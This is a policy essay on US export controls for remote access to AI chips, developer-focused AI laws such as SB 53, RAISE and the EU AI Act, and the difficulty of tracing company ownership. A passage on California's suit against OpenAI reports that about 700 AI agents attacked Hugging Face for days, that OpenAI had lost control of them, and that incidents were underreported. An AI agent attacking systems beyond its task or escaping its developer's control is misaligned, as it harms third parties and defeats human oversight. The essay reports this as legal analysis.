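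BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if they are for a data centre that will give a restricted-country company a significant volume of computing. The rule controls the chips and does not declare that renting out computing is an export. Most of its odder features follow from this choice, because BIS can require a licence only when chips move or their intended use changes.

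In a hypothetical case, a Norwegian operator called Fjordline orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker. One of its customers, Meridian Robotics, wants to rent 1,000 of the chips. Meridian is registered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

The server maker needs a licence before it ships if it knows that Meridian has already signed. The requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Reason to know also counts, so the server maker cannot defend itself by saying it never asked about Fjordline's customers. But if it asked, got a believable answer and had no other warning, it probably did not need a licence, even if the answer was false.

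The remote access rule is gentler than most export law. Companies are usually strictly liable, which means they can break the rules without knowing or intending it, as Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains. A violation of the remote access rule requires knowledge, presumably because a seller cannot know who a buyer's future tenants will be.

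**Later changes of use.** Fjordline may have had no Chinese customers when the chips arrived. If it signs Meridian six months later, the server maker is not liable and the duty falls on the Norwegian side. BIS requires the data centre's owner, its operator "or other party making the transfer" to get the licence, even if that party had no part in the original purchase, for example because it bought the chips second-hand.

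Naming several parties keeps the whole duty from falling on a financing vehicle that owns the server racks but has no information about the tenants. However, the parties could then dispute which of them should have applied for the licence.

Meridian might rent from a reseller in Dubai that leases the chips from Fjordline. The licence requirement still applies, because it covers access that is "direct or indirect" and computing supplied "to or for" a restricted-country company. Fjordline then needs to know about a customer it has no contract with, so sellers have a reason to write promises about such customers into their terms.

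Fjordline might put 500 of Meridian's chips in Oslo and 500 in Bergen, so that neither site crosses the rule's threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts the sites together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether these count as linked, and to consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

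Meridian could still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but it could do five smaller training runs or answer users' requests. If Meridian's own engineers then linked the sites with software, the operators might not know.

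Chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any part of a customer, even through other companies. This requirement is broader than the licence test. If a Chinese investor holds a tenth of the shares in a French company, that company is not a restricted-country company, and Fjordline could rent to it without a licence. Fjordline is still supposed to know about the investor, perhaps because a minority shareholder sometimes has a larger, hidden interest.

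Fjordline would not need a licence if Meridian used the chips only for a commercial recommender system, which chooses the products or videos people are shown. BIS reasons that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be very valuable to a Chinese shopping or social media company.

The exemption is also the only clause in the data-centre control that depends on the workload rather than the customer. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running or trust what the tenant says.

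Operators that already served restricted-country companies above the threshold can continue for now, but they must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Even an operator that applies in good time could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to answer. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips instead.

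Companies that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", a strange penalty for serving a customer without a required licence. It may be the best BIS could do with chips that have already arrived and whose use has not changed, since there is no new transaction to punish. The penalty will deter companies that intend to keep buying Nvidia's products more than those that already have all the chips they want.

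A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country licence if the shipments are reported monthly. The exemption does not cover the control on data centres. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore import chips without a licence, but would need one to rent a large cluster to Meridian.

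BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements, or by adding the people involved to the Entity List. This gives governments that took little interest in who rents chips on their territory some reason to take more.

BIS will review applications for restricted-country customers case by case. It used to have a stated policy of normally refusing licences for advanced chips going to China, but it has announced no such policy for these applications. A licence could come with conditions, such as regular reports on what Meridian was running, and some might resemble those in the January rule on the H200. Depending on how BIS uses this discretion, the data-centre rule could in practice be close to a ban or to the supervised renting that Egan and Heim wanted.

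### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced this measure in its 2023 rule to compare chips that do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The formula is

TPP = (trillions of operations per second at peak) × (number of bits in each operation).

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Chip makers sometimes advertise double the speed, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but this does not count towards TPP. Perkins Coie equate the AI Diffusion Rule's quota of 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to 15,800 each.

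To get the figure for a cluster, one adds up the chips. For H100s the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. About 333 of them, or 42 ordinary eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech is said to have rented in Indonesia would come to nearly seven times the threshold, assuming they were as fast as a B200. Meridian's 1,000 H100s, at 15.8 million TPP, also exceed it.

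TPP measures how fast a cluster could work, whereas the total FLOP in a training run also depends on how long the chips run. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days. That is roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047, which the same chips would need more than ten years to reach. Heim and Egan's example of a run worth reporting needed 48,000 H100s, 63 times as many.

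The remote access rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the schemes for checking training runs did. BIS justifies this by saying that this much computing power can be used for "training or running" advanced models, so it is also considering their use to answer users' requests. A low threshold also makes it harder to hide a big run by splitting it. To hide a run that needed the equivalent of 48,000 H100s, Meridian would have to spread it over more than 60 unconnected data centres.

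It is less clear whose computing counts towards the total. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to a significant volume for "an entity" and in another to significant volumes for "companies". If the limit applies to each customer separately, Fjordline could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence, but if it applies to all of them together, the second customer would put Fjordline over the limit. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing as subjects companies should consider commenting on.

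### Data centres inside the United States

The licence requirement almost certainly does not cover data centres in the United States, although Stan describes it as applying to a data centre "anywhere" and the rule refers to data centres "wherever located". A licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, which US export law defines as a change of use or user within a foreign country. Moving a chip from an American warehouse to an American data centre is none of these. BIS also describes the targets as "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule.

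Nanos and colleagues reached the same conclusion two weeks after the rule took effect, writing that it was still legal for Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The headquarters test does not close this gap either, because it too applies only to destinations outside the United States.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument for the rule. If a rented chip in Malaysia is as useful to a Shenzhen company as one it owns, so is a rented chip in Texas. The US government does have more power over an operator on its own soil. It can obtain the operator's records with a warrant, send inspectors, and use other laws against a particular tenant. But somebody has to know that there is a tenant worth investigating, and the customer-identification proposal that would have made American providers check their foreign customers has not become a rule.

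For now, the clearest legal way for a Chinese developer to get a large amount of American computing power without a US export licence is to rent it in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could change this by treating remote access as the export, which would make the location of the chips matter less. BIS might then be able to require a licence for a Chinese company's use of a cluster in Texas.

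### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster write that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given remote access to companies from restricted countries. These assertions could matter more to the operators of those data centres than the new licence.

Data centre operators have a good defence in BIS's own past statements. According to Wiley, US export controls before this rule did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have needed a licence. An operator that read BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions and rented computing power to a Chinese company in 2025 was relying on what the regulator had published.

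BIS might answer that such opinions concern the service, while the licence requirement concerns the chips. Since 2023 sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips that are "for" a company from a restricted country. If an operator ordered 15,000 chips because a Chinese tenant had agreed to rent all of them for years, the chips were arguably for the tenant, even though the operator owned them. A court might accept this argument for a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, but it is much less convincing for an ordinary cloud company with one Chinese tenant among hundreds. It is also hard to explain why BIS needed a new requirement if the old one already covered rentals.

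The uncertainty makes the 90-day deadline more awkward, because an operator applying for a licence has to tell BIS whom it has been serving and with how many chips. If BIS thinks the earlier service was illegal, the application is also evidence of a violation. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS allowed operators to continue using their chips and, in the next sentence, explained where to find the procedure for companies to report their own violations. Some operators may decide it is safer to drop the customer quietly, in which case BIS learns nothing about what the customer was doing.

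### Nationality as a test of danger

BIS wants the rule to prevent advanced models from helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyberattacks or spread disinformation, which are all familiar concerns in AI safety. But the licence depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, which is at best indirect evidence of whether a training run is dangerous.

Larkspur, the American company that told its provider it was training small models for drug research, rents 50,000 H100s with a combined TPP of 790 million, about 66 times the threshold. If the chips are in the United States, the rule does not apply. If they are in Norway, the operator still needs no licence, because Larkspur is not a restricted-country company. Even in Malaysia, an American operator could bring in the chips and rent them to Larkspur, and would only have to file monthly reports on the shipments,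 which list how many chips arrived but not what anyone trains on them. Larkspur could be building a model that is very good at attacking computer networks, and the rule would not require anyone to ask what it was training.

Fjordline needs a licence even if Meridian wants to use its 1,000 chips to teach warehouse robots to stack boxes. It would also need one for a Haitian or Zimbabwean company, because the group of countries comes from a list of arms embargoes, some of which are about civil wars and repression rather than any ability to build advanced AI.

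The rule makes more sense as a response to the danger that a rival government will use a model for its armed forces or intelligence services. The Chinese state has a great deal of influence over Chinese companies, and a model that begins as a commercial product can end up in military use, so the location of a company's headquarters is relevant to this risk. It is of very little use in predicting whether a developer will lose control of its own system, release a model that criminals can misuse, or skip the tests that would have revealed a problem, since an American or French developer can do all of these too.

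The rule may slow Chinese developers down, and some people would still count that as a gain for safety because a larger lead would let American companies take more care. But the rule doesn't require them to take more care, and a company far ahead of China may still be racing other American companies. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips also has a stronger reason to train on hardware that no American provider can observe.

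A more practical benefit is that licensing could produce records for a later safety rule to build on. To comply, chip sellers, operators and resellers will have to establish who is using the computing under thousands of contracts. Once a company has a process for finding a customer's ultimate parent and counting the chips it rents, recording the same information for every customer would take little extra work. For now, though, an operator can stop asking questions once it is satisfied that a customer has no tie to a restricted country, before it has asked anything about the model.

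The Bureau of Industry and Security could in principle write an export licence that depended on the size of a training run or the developer's safety tests, and apply it to every customer of a foreign data centre. It could not use the same power over a company that trains on American chips in an American building, because nothing has been exported. The 2024 customer-identification proposal had a similar limit. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent more computing power than almost anyone, are American companies, and licensing their training runs in the United States would require a different law, not just redrafted rules.

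## The case for holding the AI developer responsible instead

When OpenAI and Anthropic train models in the United States, some laws already regulate them as the developers, whoever owns the chips. Supporters of this position think the duties belong with the developer. They want the law to treat a compute provider more like an electricity company, which must deliver power safely but isn't responsible for what a factory makes with it.

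### What the developer decides and can test

The developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the abilities it trains for. It also decides which safeguards to add and whether to release the model, and it can test how well the model performs dangerous tasks. A computing provider might notice a large training run from its power meters, but it can't tell from them what the model is for, because a model for designing medicines and one for attacking computer networks can draw the same power for the same number of weeks.

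California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed its usual safeguards during experiments, and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. If the allegations are true, people inside OpenAI made those choices, and the firms that rent it chips probably could not have seen them being made.

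The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for parties the state has not identified. Bonta named no compute provider, and wrote that the companies developing these models "bear the responsibility of doing so safely". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply is an objection to suing only one developer, and includes no reason to sue compute providers.

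The same case also counts against letting developers check themselves. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators after publicly disclosing 27. But a cloud company's records would hardly have helped, since they would have shown that the chips were busy but not what the agents were attacking. An inspector examining the developer, with access to its models and test logs, might have done better.

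A duty on the developer also works where provider checks are weakest, namely when a company trains on chips owned by its own corporate group or splits its work among several providers.

The economic argument comes from Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Larkspur, the hypothetical company renting 50,000 H100s, already has the staff and access to test its model. Its provider would have to hire researchers, obtain the model and learn how it works before running the same test. If both companies were liable, each might leave the testing to the other. A provider that had to pay for its customers' mistakes would also want to see their code, and many customers compete with it.

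### Three laws that regulate developers

The European Union, California and New York all place the main duties in their AI laws on developers. The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider", which is easy to confuse with a compute provider.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Model duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
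| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | $500 million a year or more |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million at first, up to $3 million for later violations |
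| Direct duties on compute providers | None | None | None |

The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Act presumes that these stricter rules apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue otherwise. About 2,900 H100 chips running at 40 percent of top speed would reach that figure in 100 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

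Developers in the stricter group must also protect the physical infrastructure behind the model. A developer that rents its chips does not control the building they are in, so it has to get security commitments from the compute provider by contract. The Act therefore affects compute providers through their customers but gives the providers no duties of their own. The developer must document how much compute the training used, but the Act does not require the compute provider to confirm the figure.

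The Commission gained the power to evaluate these developers' models, restrict access to them and impose the fines only in August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese report on the new powers, adds that people working with AI developers can now report violations to the EU confidentially. With so few inspectors, the AI Office will probably depend heavily on such reports and on what developers tell it.

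California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A "large frontier developer", one above both the compute and revenue thresholds, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not prescribe how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

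The only part of SB 53 about supplying compute is a plan for a public cloud cluster called CalCompute, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, but put the state's financial regulator in charge of enforcing it. The new version explicitly excludes companies that only host models developed by others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must give the regulator the names of certain beneficial owners, so New York will get from developers some of the information that Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to collect. The firm warned in April that the federal government might challenge both state laws, because President Trump had ordered agencies to contest state AI rules they considered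 too burdensome.

Larkspur's run of just over 10²⁶ FLOP would bring it under both state laws as soon as it started training. But if its revenue is below $500 million, it does not have to publish a safety plan or tell New York who owns it. It must publish a short report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, only if it releases the model. It would still have to report serious incidents, but most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage.

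This is a strange result for a company that can spend $350 million on one training run. The revenue test spares small firms a burden, but a well-funded start-up may have no revenue for years. The California legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), where it wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. The fines are also small for such a company. SB 53's maximum penalty, $1 million according to BillTrack50 (2025), is about 0.3 percent of the cost of Larkspur's run.

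Bonta brought the OpenAI case under two broader laws, which prohibit unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that both defendants committed 80 violations, one per incident, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if the court counted every customer misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could matter much more than the penalties.

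### Why courts usually spare the supplier

The laws on developers fit an older legal practice of holding the wrongdoer responsible, but not general suppliers unless they know about the wrong or take part in it.

In the EU, a company that stores customers' material is not liable for illegal activity or content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. The EU adopted this rule in 2000 and kept it in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lists cloud computing among the services it may protect. The act also bars governments from requiring these companies to monitor everything they store.

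Whether a provider renting chips to Larkspur keeps its protection depends on whether the conduct it knows about is illegal. Suppose an engineer at the provider learns that Larkspur skipped a test of whether its model could help with biological weapons. If no law requires the test, skipping it is reckless but not illegal, and the provider keeps its protection. If the AI Act requires the test, the engineer's knowledge might end that protection. Stricter duties on developers could therefore expose providers to more liability too. The rule less clearly applies once Larkspur has downloaded the model and the provider no longer stores anything.

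American courts have been at least as protective. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an Islamic State attack in Istanbul argued that social media companies had helped the group by letting it use their platforms and doing little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). The justices worried that ordinary merchants might otherwise become liable for any misuse of their goods.

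The reasoning in *Taamneh* protects a compute provider less than it protects a social network. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), courts consider how knowing the help was together with how substantial it was, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A cluster of 50,000 chips is far more substantial help than a free account on a website, so a victim might need to prove less about what the provider knew. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that banks might fare worse than social media companies because they know more about their customers, and a provider with a handful of huge customers is more like a bank in this respect.

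In March 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case. Sony and other rights holders had won a judgment of over $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had shared pirated music. Cox had received 163,148 infringement notices and ended service for only 32 subscribers, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*.

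All nine justices nevertheless sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A rights holder can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to that purpose. Cox had done neither, since people use the internet for many lawful purposes, and knowing that some subscribers broke the law was not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but left open the possibility of holding a provider liable for aiding and abetting if it took affirmative steps to encourage infringement.

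In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects lawyers to cite the decision in disputes about AI systems that go wrong. A compute provider would have a good argument under it, because AI chips have many lawful uses. Even a cluster built for Larkspur is tailored to training models, which is legal. A neocloud that advertised itself to developers wanting to evade safety rules would have a weaker argument.

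*Taamneh* and *Cox* both concern whether a company must pay for someone else's wrongdoing, and each interprets a particular body of law. Neither prevents Congress from requiring providers to identify customers or report large training runs, just as it already requires banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. The decisions are a strong argument against making providers compensate victims, but only a weak one against making them keep good records. Most supporters of provider checks can therefore accept both decisions.

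### When the developer is out of reach

A law on developers works only if somebody can find them and make them obey. Mann notes in passing that copyright infringers are harder to find than internet providers, which is largely why Sony sued Cox. Some developers that rent chips may likewise be harder to find than their computing providers. A computing provider has a building, a power contract and a continuing need for new hardware, so a government usually knows where to find it.

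Some developers may not tell the state that they are covered. SB 53 applies to anyone who starts a large enough training run, but state officials have no list of such runs to check reports against. If Larkspur tells nobody about its run, the company that rents it the chips may be the only outsider with evidence that the run exists. California must review its definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Provider records are an obvious way to verify this, but SB 53 does not require providers to supply them.

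A supporter of developer-only duties could reply that investigators can already get these records with a warrant. But investigators need a suspect before they can get a warrant, and the records may list only a shell company.

Other developers are abroad. Meridian Robotics, the hypothetical Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, rents its chips in Norway. If it sells a general-purpose model in Europe, the AI Act applies to it, and it must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can then threaten to take the model off the market. If Meridian uses the model only inside China, the EU and California have little leverage over it, but Norway can still inspect Fjordline, the operator, and order it to cut off Meridian's access to the chips.

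Even a foreign developer that wants European customers may escape much of the pressure by publishing its model for anyone to download. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but people would already have copies.

A developer can also be easy to find but unable to pay for the damage it causes. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company has $20 million and a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a $1 million test that removed the danger would be worth doing. But the company can never pay more than its $20 million, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $200,000. If it cares only about money, it will skip the test.

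Making a wealthy provider liable would change the calculation, because the provider could refuse to rent the chips until Larkspur or any other developer had done the test. But a heavily indebted neocloud might have no more money to pay victims than the developer renting from it. The law could instead require developers to buy insurance, which would leave responsibility with them, though someone would have to check that they had bought it before the training run began. Neither liability nor insurance is enough for the worst outcomes. No company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, so a government has to prevent that kind of harm.

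The argument for developer duties is strongest for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They are easy to find, have a great deal to lose, and hold most of the information regulators want about their models. Developer duties formally apply to Larkspur but depend on its honesty, and a check by the computing provider could reveal both the training run and the owners. For Meridian, the provider may be the only party that a European or American government can compel.

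Neither approach does much about a customer who downloads a powerful open model and trains away its safeguards, which may take only a few rented chips for a few days. SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear to cover only those who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP themselves, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its maker only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A computing provider looking for large training runs would miss this customer too.

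## Can a provider find out who owns its customer?

Supporters of provider checks want compute providers to find out which people own or control a customer. The remote access rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a customer can hide its owner for a few hundred dollars, neither scheme will achieve much, and people who would leave the duties with the developer have a good argument. Compute providers have little experience of such checks. Banks and the firms that set up companies have much more, and several governments have built ownership registers that were meant to make the checks easier.

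### Following the shares

To find out who owns a customer, a provider starts with the customer's list of shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the provider needs that company's list too, and so on until it reaches people, a government, or a public company with thousands of small investors. Each company may be in a different country, and in many countries outsiders have no right to see the list.

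Most rules spare the searcher some of this work by setting a threshold, often 25 percent, below which an owner doesn't count. Take Meridian Robotics, the hypothetical Singapore company that wants to rent 1,000 chips in Norway. Suppose a Dubai investment firm holds 40 percent of Meridian, a Shenzhen company holds 60 percent of the Dubai firm, and one man owns all of the Shenzhen company. His indirect stake in Meridian is

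100% × 60% × 40% = 24%,

which is just under the threshold.

That is roughly his share of Meridian's profits, but it understates his control of the company. With 60 percent of the Dubai firm, he can choose its directors, who vote its entire 40 percent stake in Meridian. If small investors hold the rest of Meridian and only half of those shares vote, the Dubai firm has 40 votes out of 70 and wins even if every other voter opposes it. Adding another 60-percent-owned firm to the chain would cut his calculated stake to 14.4 percent without changing his control.

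British law avoids this result because it doesn't multiply the percentages. Someone with a majority stake in a company counts as holding everything that company holds, so if Meridian were British, the man in Shenzhen would count as holding 40 percent of it.

Ownership rules usually add a second test for people who control a company by other means, as the 2024 customer-identification proposal did. This test is closer to what a government wants to know, but it is much harder for a provider to apply. A lender that can demand its money back at a day's notice may control a start-up without owning any shares. Five brothers with 20 percent each may always vote together, and the share register would not show it.

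An owner can also hire a nominee, who holds the shares or sits on the board in his own name but follows someone else's instructions. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, lists nominee directors and shareholders among the ordinary services of firms that sell ready-made companies. A provider that obtains the shareholder list will find the nominee on it, because he is the legal shareholder. To learn who the real owner is, the provider has to ask the customer, and the customer can lie.

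### What the sellers of companies ask for

*Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, is the best-known test of whether rules on company ownership work in practice. They wanted to know how easily someone could buy an untraceable shell company, one with no real business and no record of its owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that the authorities can find out who owns a company. The researchers argued that meeting this requirement depended on the firms that form companies, because few public registries at the time collected ownership information and the police in one country have little power in another.

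Around 2010 and 2011, the team posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In a typical email, the consultant said he wanted to set up a company to lower his taxes, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm would need.

The team assigned different versions of the email at random. In the control version the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or Austria. In another he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement, which should have suggested bribery. In a third he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidelines treat as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the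 FATF rules or offered extra money for confidentiality.

Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document. This includes the 22 percent that asked for no identity documents at all. The rest split about evenly between firms that asked for a certified document and firms that refused the business, going by the counts in a later paper by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

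The warning signs made less difference than they should have. In the international sample, 8.7 percent of the control emails and 8.9 percent of the corruption emails led to an offer of a company with no documents required. For the terrorism emails, the rate was 5.4 percent. Telling firms about the FATF rule had no clear effect, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the main problem. American firms made fewer such offers when the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, which they had reason to fear. Their rate fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

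A firm's location mattered more than the customer's story. A buyer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer without documents, but fewer than eight in developed countries. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, the team received no such offers. Findley and colleagues point out that several places that regulate these firms had nearly perfect records. This is good evidence for provider checks, because it suggests that private firms will ask for identification when a government licenses them and inspects their files.

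The results were much worse in the separate US sample, where firms asked for no identification in 41.5 percent of replies. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to sell an untraceable company. The 2024 customer-identification proposal was much stricter with foreign customers than with American ones, so a foreigner could have avoided the stricter rules by buying a real American company and renting the chips in its name.

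The experiment is a limited guide to compute providers. The researchers never bought a company, so they could not tell whether firms that asked for no identification by email would have required a passport before completing the sale. They found the firms through web searches because many countries have no official list of them. About half of the emails in the international sample and more than three-quarters in the American sample got no answer. Some firms might have ignored the emails to avoid suspicious customers, so the researchers later sent those that had not replied a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent did not answer that email either.

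More importantly, the experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, which is only the first step in finding an owner. A firm that demanded a notarised passport counted as fully compliant, although a hired front man can get his passport notarised too, so the results may overstate how well the system identifies owners. On the other hand, a company-formation firm may earn a few hundred dollars from a customer it never meets, whereas renting out 50,000 chips involves far more money and direct contact with the customer.

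The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new ownership laws. Ten percent of approaches led to an offer without documents, up from 8.7 percent, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Findley and colleagues are cautious about the trend because the second pool of firms was different, but they find it hard to argue that the rules had become more effective.

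Banks have stricter duties than most company-formation firms, and the researchers tested them too. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that they formed real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies looked like obvious risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks barely distinguished between them, either in whether they offered an account or in how well they identified the owners. The amount of money the customer offered made just as little difference, so greed doesn't explain the result very well. The researchers think the explanation might be habit, with bank staff following the same script for every customer.

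### Three public registers

A provider would need to trust its customer less if it could look up the customer's owner in an official register. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each tried to build such a register, with quite different results.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Since March 2025, only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state | Most companies formed in the UK | Companies formed in each member state |
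| Who can look | Government agencies, and banks with the customer's consent | Anyone, free of charge | Authorities, banks and others with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a "legitimate interest" |
| What the registrar checks | Very little about whether a report is true | Since November 2025, the identity of the people named | Varies by country |

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to end the trade in anonymous American companies. From January 2024, most small companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who controlled them or owned at least 25 percent. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In March 2025 it dropped the requirement for every company formed in the United States. Sanneh (2026) writes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration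 "eliminated most U.S. beneficial ownership reporting". Foreign companies that still have to report can leave out their American owners.

Egan and Heim hoped compute providers could use this register against shell companies, but even at its fullest it would probably have disappointed them. Congress gave access to government agencies and banks, so a cloud company could not have searched it without a change in the law. Companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, an American office and over $5 million in yearly sales did not have to report, presumably because they are hard to hide. A firm that rents a large cluster could easily meet all three conditions and still have a secretive owner.

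The British register has been open to everyone since 2016, and for most of that time it relied on companies to report their owners truthfully. Findley and colleagues found that one company had named its owner as Mr Jesus Christ, living in "Heaven", and another had listed a Mr XXXXXX. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and the government gave existing ones a year to do the same. They can do this online with a photo document or through an authorised agent. These agents include company-formation firms, the same kind of business that did so badly in the experiment.

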